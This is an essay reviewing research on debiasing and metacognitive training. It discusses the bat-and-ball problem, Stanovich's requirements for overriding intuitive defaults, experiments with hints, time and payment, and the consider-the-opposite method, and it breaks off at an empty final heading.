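# How far debiasing and metacognitive training can override inherited thinking defaults

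## What a thinking default is and what training could change

Debiasing is the attempt to reduce cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgment from a stated standard such as logic, probability or a person's own aims. Psychologists have worked on it for about half a century. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) sorts their attempts into changing people's incentives, changing how choices are presented, and training people. Training is the most demanding approach for people, because they have to apply what they learned in situations that haven't been changed to help them. Some training teaches rules of statistics or logic, and some aims to improve metacognition, which is judging and steering one's own thinking, including deciding whether to think for longer. The habits that training tries to change may be old, and evolution may have shaped some of them for purposes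 other than the thinker's own.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

For most people "10 cents" comes to mind at once, and it is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used this as one of three items in a test. In another, lily pads double their area every day and cover a lake in 48 days, and test-takers had to say when they covered half of it. The right answer is 47 days, though 24 is tempting. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities. A third of them got every item wrong, and 17% got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, just under half had a perfect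 score.

Several details suggest that the wrong answer comes first. People who ended up with 5 cents had often written 10 cents and crossed it out, and Frederick never saw the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves. The arithmetic is not the main obstacle, since people do far better on a similar problem that brings no easy answer to mind, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

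"Ten cents" is a default, the answer or way of proceeding that a person falls back on without deliberate effort. Evans and Stanovich (2013) argue in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* that fast processes supply such defaults, and that deliberate reasoning may or may not intervene. They define deliberate reasoning as thinking that lets people work through hypothetical cases and relies heavily on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Fast thinking is often right, and people can still reach wrong answers when they think slowly. The popular picture of two "systems" in the head is disputed. Critics call such theories vague and poorly supported, and Evans and Stanovich themselves have dropped the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because fast thinking involves many different processes.

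### When checking pays

Acting on a first answer is not always a mistake, because checking it takes time and effort that could be used elsewhere. Everyone therefore needs a deliberation policy, which is an explicit or implicit rule for when to think further and when to act. Such a policy can go wrong, as a small numerical example shows.

Option A is worth 10. Option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18, so it is worth 9 on average. An agent that acts now takes A and gets 10. An agent that first checks what B is worth loses 1 by checking, but can then take B if it is worth 18 and A otherwise. Its choices are worth 14 on average, so it ends up with 13 after subtracting the 1 for the check, which is 3 better than acting now.

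Now suppose the agent deducts 5 for a check when the correct deduction is 1. It expects 14 minus 5, or 9, from checking, which is less than the 10 it gets from A, so it takes A without looking. Its reasoning is valid given that deduction, but it ends up with 3 less per choice, on average, than if it had checked.

Changing the odds would not make this agent check. Let *p* be the chance that B is worth 18. A check adds at most about 4.4 to the best unchecked choice, when *p* is five ninths and the two options look equally good. A charge of 5 therefore rules out checking at any odds, although at the true cost of 1 the agent ought to check whenever *p* is between one in eight and nine in ten. Higher stakes can make the agent check. If every payoff in the original example doubled, the check would add 8, which is more than the charge. The agent would therefore look careless when stakes are low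 and prudent when they are high. An agent for whom checking really did cost 5 would look the same, so nobody could tell the two apart from their choices alone.

An agent's charge for checking may be too high because an outer optimizer set it. An outer optimizer is a process outside the agent that shaped its rules by a criterion of its own. Natural selection is the obvious example. Suppose the agents in a population differ only in how much they charge themselves for checking, and a process copies whichever ones do best by its criterion. If a check burns energy that counts for 5 by that criterion but only 1 by the agents' own aims, the agents that charge 5 will come to outnumber the rest. The charge can also become too high without any initial clash of aims. A check may have counted for 5 by both measures in the surroundings where the copying took place, and the charge may have stayed at 5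 after the true figure fell.

In either case, the criterion need not be the agent's own. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a forum summary of work by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, draws the same contrast for living things: evolution builds organisms to further their genes' interests, which can differ from the organisms' own.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a passage quoted in the forum post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, wrote that people apparently find mental effort "at least mildly unpleasant" and avoid it where they can. *Overcoming Miserly Processing* (Stanovich, 2020) explains that the kind of thinking that can solve unfamiliar problems is slow, ties up attention, interrupts whatever else a person is doing and can be very unpleasant, so people tend to use the method that takes the least effort. This doesn't show that thinking feels more unpleasant than it should, because the feeling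 could accurately reflect the time and attention that thinking takes. Nor does it show whether people inherit the feeling. Stanovich does think that the modern world is rather hostile to fast thinking, partly because advertisers and others take advantage of people who rely on it.

### Three requirements for beating a default

The charge explains only one way of reaching a wrong answer. Stanovich lists three things a person needs to override a misleading default.

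The person has to notice that the first answer may be wrong. Psychologists call this conflict detection, which means sensing, often as a dip in confidence, that the answer clashes with something else one knows. Stanovich points out that people taking an intelligence test don't have to detect the need for careful thought themselves, because they already know the test requires it. People given the bat-and-ball problem get no such warning. Training could teach people which situations tend to mislead, or it could get them to check more often in general, which would change the deliberation policy.

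Noticing is of little use without mindware, the learned rules and knowledge a person needs to produce a better answer. For the bat and ball, the mindware is the algebra of subtracting the $1 difference from the total and halving the remainder. For a judgment about a hospital's success rate, it might be the rule that results from small samples vary more than results from large ones. Providing mindware is the most familiar use of training because it is ordinary teaching.

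Finally, the person has to make the correction by holding back the first answer, working out the other one, and preferring it. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould described how hard this can be, using a well-known problem about Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. People judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The combination cannot be more likely. Gould knew this but kept feeling that Linda could not be just a bank teller. Practice could make the correction easier, and so could more time or fewer distractions.

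These requirements depend on one another. If a person has never learned the relevant rule, there is no conflict with the default to notice, and urging them to think harder will not teach them the rule. Thinking harder can also go wrong. Stanovich describes people who deliberate only about the first version of the problem that occurred to them.

Stanovich therefore arranges the possibilities on a scale from no mindware to mindware so practised that it works automatically. *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (Burič, 2023) reproduces a later, five-stage version. The last column below adds what training would have to supply at each stage.

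| State of the mindware | What happens when the default misleads | What training would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No conflict arises and the default stands | The rule itself |
| Learned, but conflict goes unnoticed | A better answer is possible, but the person does not look for it | Recognition of when the rule applies |
| Learned, but hard to apply | The person probably notices the conflict and probably gives in to the default | Practice in carrying the correction through |
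| Learned and easier to apply | The person probably corrects the default | More practice, if the correction is to become effortless |
| Automatic | The right answer comes to mind unaided | Care about cases where the rule does not fit |

The scale is a theory, and Burič's own test mostly failed to support it. Burič gave 196 adults two kinds of reasoning problem, some of which had a tempting wrong answer. In one kind, people had to say whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. They averaged 3.5 out of 4 when the believable answer was also the logical one, and less than 1 out of 4 when the two clashed. They were also less confident on the clashing problems, with a standardized effect size of 0.77 (the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large). So people seemed to sense some conflict, even though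 most answered wrongly.

But people who could readily apply the relevant rules were no better at detecting conflict on all but one of the measures, although Stanovich's model predicts that they should be. Burič suggests that this may be because the right answer dominates from the start, leaving no conflict to detect. One correlational study with two kinds of problem cannot settle the matter, but it makes the link between practising a rule and noticing when to use it look less secure than the table implies. The three requirements themselves are largely unaffected.

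### Override and replacement

Two people can reach the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem in different ways that an ordinary test score does not distinguish. One way is override, in which "10 cents" still comes to mind and deliberate thought corrects it. The other is replacement, in which "5 cents" comes to mind first and needs no correction.

Researchers separate intuitive answers from deliberate ones by asking people to answer the same problem twice. In Burič's version, people first had to respond within five or seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which leaves little working memory for deliberate reasoning. Then they answered again with no deadline and no dots. A correct first answer suggests that the person did not need to deliberate, and a wrong first answer followed by a correct one suggests that deliberation overrode the default. The method is imperfect because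 a quick thinker may manage some reasoning in seven seconds, and a guess can be right.

Intuition, like deliberation, can produce correct answers, so replacement is not the contradiction it may seem to anyone who thinks of fast thinking as the source of errors and slow thinking as the cure. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews the evidence in several fields and finds no solid evidence that one kind of answer comes only from deliberation.

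The difference between overriding a default and replacing it matters for training. Someone who relies on override must notice the problem and make the effort every time, so any tendency to overweight the effort of thinking also applies every time. Replacing the default avoids this. In the example with options A and B, it would be like knowing at a glance what B was worth.

The new default can also mislead. Suppose someone has learned to solve the bat-and-ball problem by subtracting the dollar from the $1.10 total and halving the rest. They then meet a version in which the bat costs $1, instead of $1 more than the ball. The ball now costs 10 cents, but the trained habit gives 5. A study that tests people only on problems where the old default fails could miss this error.

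### Transfer, retention and four ways to train

A higher score on problems people have practised shows little more than that they were paying attention. The more important questions are how far the improvement extends to other problems and how long it lasts.

Near transfer is improvement on new problems with the same structure as the trained ones. For example, a person who has learned to solve the bat-and-ball problem might then correctly price a cup and saucer that cost $2.20 together and differ by $2. Far transfer is improvement on problems with a different structure or in a different setting, without a reminder of the training. Solving the lily-pad problem after training on the bat-and-ball problem would be a modest case of far transfer.

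The absence of a reminder matters because people who are reminded don't have to notice for themselves when to apply their training. To test training without a reminder, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) taught graduate students to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and measured the effect with a business case without telling the students that it was a test of the training.

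Retention is how much of an effect remains after a delay. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* cites studies that found better judgments as long as three months after training. Retention can occur without transfer, since a person may remember a trick for years and never use it outside the kind of problem they learned it on.

As for how to train people, much of the field still works from a list that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff drew up in 1982. Fischhoff separated biases that lie in the task from biases that lie in the person. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) explain that anyone who blames the person takes the situation as more or less fixed, and so tries to equip people with training, knowledge and tools. Fischhoff's list has four training procedures:

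- warning people that a bias may affect their judgment;
- telling them in which direction it tends to push;
- giving them feedback on their own judgments;
- coaching them at length.

With the bat-and-ball problem, a trainer could give a warning that it is trickier than it looks. To teach the direction of the bias, the trainer would add that people tend to price the ball too high. Giving feedback would mean telling a person that their answer of 10 cents was wrong, and coaching would mean taking them through the algebra on one problem after another until they could do it alone. Trainers often combine these procedures. The games that Sellier and colleagues used draw on all four, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the effect.

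The procedures also differ in which of Stanovich's requirements they can meet. Coaching can teach a missing rule and provide the practice needed to use it. Feedback can reveal an error that felt like a correct answer, but it may not show the person how to fix it. A warning alone helps only with noticing, so it can improve answers only for people who already have the mindware they need but aren't using it.

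## Experiments that only ask people to think harder

If people answer "10 cents" because they don't bother to check, getting them to check should remove most of the errors. Researchers have tried this with extra time, warnings, hints and large sums of money, without teaching any new method. Their results show how much a trainer could gain by changing only when and how much people deliberate.

### Slowing down

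Most experiments on thinking speed compare people who have to answer fast with people who have to take their time. The slow group usually does better, but that doesn't show that slowing down helps, because hurrying may have hurt the fast group. In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) therefore added a control group that worked at its own pace.

In an online study, 1,706 people in the United States gave 23,292 answers. Everyone got 12 problems, including the Linda problem, with two for each of six well-known biases. One group had to give the first answer that came to mind, and another had to reflect deeply on each problem before answering. A further group could earn 50 cents if one of their answers, picked at random, was right.

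| Instruction | Typical time per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Give your first answer, fast | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer (control) | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Give your best answer, for a possible bonus | 35 seconds | 60.6% |
| Reflect deeply, then answer | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

Hurrying lowered performance by 6.7 percentage points, while slowing down raised it by only 2.7. That gain is doubtful because it was statistically significant in only one of the five main analyses, and in none once Lawson and colleagues adjusted for the slow group, which happened to know slightly more of the relevant rules.

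The 9.4-point gap between the fast and slow groups is about as large as the gap between people who score one point apart on Frederick's three-item Cognitive Reflection Test. About 70% of the 9.4 points comes from the harm done by hurrying, so the benefit of slowing down is much smaller than the full gap. People in a fifth group answered every problem twice, first fast and then after reflection. Their scores rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, which only brought them level with the control group.

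Lawson and colleagues checked whether the slow group may not have tried, since reflecting takes more effort than answering quickly. When they excluded people who seemed not to have followed their instructions, hurrying still did more harm than slowing down did good. A teacher or manager who tells people to slow down would face the same reluctance to make the effort anyway.

Knowing the relevant rule mattered far more. At least a day before the main problems, participants had answered easier questions that depended on the same rules but had no tempting wrong answer. One was whether Sally's car is most likely to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. Anyone who ranks the combination last has some grasp of the rule that the Linda problem requires. In the control group, people who had got both easy questions about a rule right solved 68.5% of the matching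 hard problems, compared with 26.5% for people who had missed both.

Some of that difference reflects general ability, because people who knew an unrelated rule also tended to give better answers. But when Lawson and colleagues analyzed both kinds of knowledge together, knowing the matching rule predicted success more than three times as strongly as knowing an unrelated one.

The instruction to reflect helped people who knew the rule no more than it helped anyone else, even though slowing down gave them a chance to recall it. People who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test did benefit more from knowing the rule than low scorers did. They may be better at seeing where a rule applies, which an instruction to take longer doesn't teach. They may also just be better with numbers, as researchers still dispute what the test measures.

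### Telling people that their answer is wrong

People who slow down may still check badly, or check the wrong thing. A more forceful approach is to tell them outright that the default is wrong. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick did this as part of 59 studies of the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 70,000 participants. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd discusses the studies in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, and an economics blog post, *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), gives many of the figures. In some versions, the bat and ball cost $110 together and the right answer was $5.

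| What people read along with the problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 13% |
| "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" | 23% |
| A hint that 10 cents is not the answer | 16 to 23 points more than without the hint |
| A suggestion to consider 10 | 19% |
| A suggestion to consider 5 | 31% |
| A statement that the answer is 5, and a request to enter it | 77% |

Meyer and Frederick tried several warnings, including the simple one, on 3,219 people. The effects of the other wordings ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 17.

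The hint ruled out the default answer, but many of the 7,766 people in those experiments still failed, and in some experiments most did. The suggestion to consider 5 went further and gave people the correct answer. They could check it by noticing that a $5 ball means a $105 bat and that the two add up to $110, but fewer than a third answered correctly. Part of the improvement may have come from being asked to consider any answer at all, because suggesting the wrong one also helped a little, as Meyer pointed out in an online discussion.

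Meyer and Frederick use the hint to sort people into three groups. The "reflective" solve the problem on the first attempt. The "careless" answer 10 but change to 5 when told that 10 is wrong. The "hopeless" are "unable or unwilling to compute the correct response" even then, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

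Careless respondents already had the mindware, meaning the knowledge and strategies needed to solve the problem, but hadn't used it. In the three experiments that gave the hint after a first answer, accuracy rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how common careless respondents are. If 13 people in 100 solve the problem unaided and another 22 correct their answers after the hint, 65 are still wrong.

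"Hopeless" is a harsh word for those 65, who include both people who can't find the answer and people who won't look for it. Most of them can probably do the arithmetic, since people do much better on the banana and bagel problem. Meyer and Frederick suggest that people do check their first answer, but only approximately. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat $1, the prices differ by 90 cents, which is close enough to a dollar to pass a careless check.

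They tested this by making the price difference smaller. Suppose the pair still costs $1.10 but the bat costs only 50 cents more. Subtracting now gives 60 cents for the ball and leaves 50 cents for the bat, so it is hard to miss that the bat would be cheaper. As the difference shrank, participants slowed down without being told to, and the share who solved the problem rose from 14% to 57%, a larger gain than any warning or hint produced. The comparison isn't perfect, because changing the prices also changes the problem, but it suggests that many people fail because they don't detect the conflict, and can find the right answer once the default looks wrong to them.

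Taking the same test repeatedly doesn't seem to help much. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, followed 14,053 people who took the test up to 25 times. They gained 0.024 correct answers per attempt, or about one for every 40 attempts. According to the review *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, telling people whether they were right, without the short explanation that some training adds, also helps only a few, who became better at detecting conflict too.

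### Paying for right answers

Nearly a quarter of people in Meyer and Frederick's study failed to copy down a 5, so it's fair to ask whether they were trying. The study ran on Google Consumer Surveys, which puts questions to people who are waiting to read a web page. A Marginal Revolution blogger wanted to see a version that paid for correct answers, but doubted that the lack of payment explained the results. Meyer thinks payment would probably raise the share of correct answers above 77%, but adds that 80% of the wrong answers were "10", which takes more work than copying the 5. Some people may have suspected a trap. The 77% figure is poor evidence of what people can work out when they care about the answer.

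In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) used large bonuses to make people care about answering correctly. They brought 1,236 university students into a laboratory in Nairobi and gave them up to 100 minutes, though nobody used the full time. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, while others could earn about $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

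The large bonus made students spend about 40% longer on each question. On two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, one of them the bat-and-ball problem, accuracy rose from 38% to about 48%. On the other tasks, the bonus produced no statistically reliable improvement, and even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%. Economists and students who gave Enke and colleagues forecasts had expected the bonus to help much more.

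One of the harder problems shows why asking people to think harder did so little. About 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer?

Counting solves the problem. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or just under 8%. On problems of this kind, students with the large bonus spent more than seven minutes instead of five, and did no better. Extra time may not help someone who doesn't know how to combine the three percentages.

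A card puzzle compares effort and mindware more directly. Four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown, and people must choose which cards could disprove the claim that every card with an even number is green on the other side. The answer is the 8 and the brown card, and only 14% of responses were right. In another version, the cards show what people in a bar are drinking and how old they are, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18. In this version, 57% of responses correctly picked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logic is the same, so the familiar story improved accuracy by 43 percentage points. Multiplying the pay by a hundred had no reliable effect on either version.

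These results also limit how much an exaggerated sense of the effort of checking can explain. The agent that gave too much weight to that effort made better choices once the stakes were high enough, because checking revealed what option B was worth. The Nairobi students also thought longer when the stakes rose, but for most of them this was like checking B without learning its worth. Across the tasks, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. If an extra minute helps that little, stopping early may be reasonable for someone without the right mindware. The figure is a correlation, though, and people may spend longest on the problems they find hardest.

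Payment also failed in a different kind of task. *Reducing the causal illusion* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) studied the tendency to see a cause where there is none. Participants played doctors who could give an invented medicine to each of 30 patients. About 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got it, so the medicine was useless. Participants then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, and some could earn up to £2 on top of their £1 fee for a rating close to zero.

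In one experiment with 200 people, Vinas and colleagues announced the bonus just before the rating. In another, with 199 people, they announced it before the first patient, so that people could plan how to test the medicine. Neither version reduced the illusion. The ratings were more likely if the bonus had no effect than if it had one, by a factor of 6.4 in the first experiment and 4.8 in the second, which is moderate evidence that it made no difference.

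A third experiment replaced the money with advice. Some participants were asked to find out whether the medicine worked and advised to compare recoveries with and without it. They treated fewer patients and gave the medicine lower ratings, but the difference was clear only among people with a generous budget for medicine, who were the most prone to the illusion. The new goal may have helped as much as the advice, since a doctor who wants to cure everyone has little reason to leave patients untreated.

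Money can sometimes help. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* compares several techniques and recommends payment, debiasing training and asking people to justify their decisions as ways to prompt reflection. A brief delay before answering didn't work. The Nairobi results are compatible with the recommendation of payment, because payment made the students think longer, though it improved their answers only where thinking longer was enough.

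### How much error is a lack of effort?

In the experiment by Lawson and colleagues, the control group got 41% of answers wrong, and the instruction to reflect removed about one error in 15. In Nairobi, the large bonus removed about one in six errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test but did not reliably reduce other errors. The hint that 10 is wrong may remove between a fifth and a quarter of errors on the bat-and-ball problem, if about 13% of people would have solved it unaided. But people given the hint don't have to notice for themselves that 10 is wrong.

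Lack of effort seems to account for a small part of the error on standard statistical problems, and a somewhat larger part on problems where almost everyone knows the relevant rule. Not knowing the rule doesn't explain all of the remaining error. In Lawson and colleagues' control group, people who knew the rule still got 31.5% of the matching problems wrong, presumably often because they didn't see that it applied. Those who had missed both easy questions testing the rule got 73.5% wrong. Teaching them the rule might close some of that 42-point gap, but probably not all of it, since people who know more rules also tend to be better at such problems in general.

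Slowing down may help people more outside the laboratory. Lawson and colleagues note that people probably think more slowly in an experiment than in everyday life, and they cite evidence that a simple prompt helps people spot false news on social media. A motivated person could also spend days on a problem, look up the rule or ask someone who knows it, but then they would be acquiring mindware, which is more than thinking harder.

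## Consider the opposite, the best-known success

People who hear only that they should think harder may go over the same reasons again. "Consider the opposite" is a more specific instruction, because it tells them what to look for. In full, it has three steps:

1. State the current judgment.
2. List reasons why it could be wrong, or the evidence that one would expect to find if the opposite were true.
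3. Judge again.

Suppose a manager feels 90% sure that a new employee will stay for at least two years. The manager then looks for reasons to doubt this, remembers that the employee has a long commute and left the last two jobs within a year, and lowers the estimate to 60%. Considering the opposite draws on knowledge that people already have but didn't use, so it can help them notice that something clashes with their first answer, but it doesn't supply missing mindware.

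### Arguing against one's own answer

People are well calibrated if they are right 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure, 90% of the time when they say 90%, and so on. Most people are overconfident. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes earlier research in which people were wrong about 20% of the time even when they said they were certain.

Koriat and colleagues suspected that people mostly consider evidence for the answer they have chosen. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered one set of questions normally, stating the probability that each answer was right. For another set, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against both answers. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better,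 and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at least 90% likely to be right.

The volunteers spent about three minutes on each of these questions, so they may have improved just because they worked harder. A second experiment, with 200 people, tested this. After choosing an answer, some people wrote one reason for it, some one reason against it, and some one of each. Calibration improved significantly only among those who wrote just a reason against their answer. Writing a reason in favour also takes effort, but it made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of it.

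More surprisingly, writing one reason of each kind didn't clearly help. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the opposing reason in these pairs often just qualified the supporting one. Arguing against oneself seems hard, since 11 of the 66 people who had to give only opposing reasons gave mostly or only supporting ones.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments with 150 people, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test their impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite, or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to see. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be fair.

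That comparison helps rule out the possibility that participants were only trying to please the experimenters. If they were, an instruction to be unbiased should have worked at least as well, because it makes what the experimenters want at least as obvious. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports that this instruction didn't reduce bias at all.

Earlier work on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable after learning it, had found a similar pattern. Koriat and colleagues report that having people explain how a different outcome could have come about greatly reduced the bias, whereas urging them to work harder or warning them about the bias didn't reduce it.

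### Car experts and a misleading price

The method also works, at least partly, on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number that one has just considered. Warnings and prizes have failed to reduce this bias. In the classic demonstration, people considered a number from a wheel of fortune before estimating the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Those who had considered 65% gave an average estimate of 45%, while those who had considered 10% gave an average of 25%.

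Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the method on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, most of whom had over ten years' experience. An experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000, then asked what they thought it was worth. Before asking for an estimate, he told half of the experts that a friend considered his figure too low (or too high), and asked them for arguments against his figure.

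Experts who weren't asked that question valued the car at an average of 3,563 marks after hearing the high figure and 2,520 after hearing the low one. Among those who were asked, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783. The gap was therefore two thirds smaller, at 347 marks instead of 1,043, although each group had only 15 experts.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better estimates. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Both averages moved closer to 3,300, but the average after the high figure moved further from 4,500.

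Mussweiler and colleagues considered whether mechanics who heard the high figure were being polite to a possible customer, and felt free to disagree with it once a friend had done so. Politeness wouldn't explain why the question also raised low estimates, since a customer is unlikely to take offence at hearing that their car is worth more. But the friend's opinion may have influenced the experts, because it indicated which way the figure was wrong.

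A second study, with 31 students, avoided both problems. The students estimated how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, and that the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Before each estimate, they said whether the chance was above or below a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments for the outcome, some three against it, and some none.

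Arguments against an outcome lowered the estimates and arguments for it raised them, whichever figure the students had seen. The random figure still affected the estimates, and the arguments didn't reliably change the size of that effect. Students who saw 20% and then argued against the outcome gave the lowest estimates. So listing arguments appears to push a judgment in the direction of the arguments, and it corrects a bias only if they oppose that bias. Mussweiler and colleagues add that someone who wrongly suspects a bias could make an accurate judgment worse by using the method.

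### Why a second explanation helps

To find out why the method works, Hirt and Markman studied a bias they could create themselves. When people explain how something might happen, they come to think it more likely. Explaining a second outcome usually undoes this effect, and there are several possible reasons why.

| What the second explanation might do | What people should then predict | What else should follow |
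|---|---|---|
| Bring new evidence to mind | Whatever the facts they now remember favour | A second explanation for the same side should not help |
| Lead people to split the difference | Something halfway between the two outcomes they explained | They should feel confident |
| Make people less certain | The middle of the scale, as a way of saying "don't know" | They should feel unsure |
| Lead people to imagine further outcomes | About the same as people who explained nothing | They should mention outcomes that nobody asked them to explain |

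These accounts are hard to tell apart when an event has only two possible outcomes, because the halfway point may also be the "don't know" answer. Hirt and Markman therefore used questions with more than two possible answers.

In their first study, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Some then had to explain why taking risks might go with success, why it might go with failure, or why there might be no connection. Afterwards, the students rated the true relationship on a 13-point scale, where 7 meant no relationship and higher numbers meant that risk-takers do better. Students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who explained only why risk-takers might fail averaged 5.9, and those who explained only why they might succeed averaged 10.1.

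Students who had explained two of the possibilities gave average ratings between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they had explained. Those who explained failure and no connection gave about the same ratings as those who explained success and no connection. If students had been averaging the two possibilities, the first group's ratings would have been much lower. Uncertainty doesn't explain the results either, since the ratings were reliably above 7 and these students were as confident as everyone else.

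The second study tested whether considering the opposite works by bringing new evidence to mind. Hirt and Markman gave 548 students facts about two high-school football teams that were about to play each other. Some students explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team, in either order. They remembered facts more favourable to that team than students who had explained nothing did, but their predictions favoured it no more. People can apparently lose the bias without remembering a more balanced set of facts.

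In their third study, Hirt and Markman asked 115 baseball fans early in the 1993 season how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their division. The average answer was 46% among fans who had explained nothing and 69% among those who had explained why the Expos might win. It was 45% among fans who went on to explain why the St. Louis Cardinals, another plausible candidate, might win. But it was still 64% among those whose second explanation was for a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that everyone expected to do badly.

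So an alternative has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to be the exact opposite. Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Chicago Cubs also moved the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time, up their predicted rankings. The fans seem to have started thinking about other possible winners without being asked, as predicted in the last row of the table.

That account may not hold for every kind of judgment. In the election study, arguments for the side the random figure already favoured pushed estimates further in that direction, whereas in the football study a second explanation for the same team removed the bias. This may be because the football students had to imagine a different result, while the election students only added arguments for the same one. A test could ask people who have just considered a price of 5,000 marks to explain why the car might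 be worth 6,000. Their estimates should stay high if the method works by bringing evidence against the anchor to mind, and fall if it works by getting people to imagine other possibilities.

Becoming less certain may also matter more when the judgment is itself a rating of confidence. In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, people were more confident when they had a strong reason for their answer (a correlation of 0.66), but the strength of the reasons against it made practically no difference from one question to the next. Having to look for opposing reasons may have made people less confident in general, without getting them to weigh those reasons on each question. A general drop in confidence would improve the calibration of overconfident people, but it would not show them which of their answers are wrong.

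Hirt and Markman removed a bias they had created a few minutes earlier, which may be easier than changing a habit or a long-held belief. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, also worked with newly formed opinions. They gave 251 people false information, retracted it, and tested several ways to undo its influence. Writing an explanation for an alternative claim had a medium-sized effect. Training people to be aware of the bias worked about as well and took participants less effort. Counter-speech, which requires more work from whoever provides it, had a very large effect.

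### When counter-reasons are hard to find

Even if giving one reason against a judgment helps, asking for ten can make hindsight bias worse, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires*.

In one experiment, Sanna and colleagues had 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They also told most of the students who had won, naming the British to some and the Gurkhas to others. Those students then estimated how likely that outcome would have seemed if they hadn't known it. Some first had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

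| What students knew and did | Average probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not know who had won | 48% |
| Knew who had won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who had won, had to list 2 ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Knew who had won, had to list 10 ways | 68% |

Students who had to list ten ways the war could have gone differently came up with nearly nine on average, so they had far more alternatives to the known outcome in mind than anyone else. They also found the task much harder. Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took this difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives. That inference is often sensible, since people usually struggle to find arguments for a weak case. It misled them here because finding ten alternatives would be hard for almost any outcome.

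Two further sets of experiments support this explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a follow-up on a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election, people who had to list 12 thoughts about how things might have turned out differently also became more biased, unless they attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* describes an experiment that changed how hard the task felt without asking for more thoughts. People who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes gave the known outcome a higher likelihood than people who didn't.

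The war study doesn't show that listing two reasons works, though later researchers have sometimes taken it as evidence that it does. The drop from 58% to 54% was not statistically significant. The study provides clearer evidence that asking for many reasons does harm than that asking for a few helps.

The harm probably comes from having to produce a set number of reasons, not from having many. Koriat and colleagues asked people for every reason they could find, so people could stop when they ran out. They gave only about three reasons per question, counting those for and against both answers, and their calibration improved. The car experts didn't have to reach a set number either. Those who had heard the high price gave an average of 2.7 arguments against it, and those who gave more tended to value the car lower, although the link was weak.

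### Tests on workplace judgments

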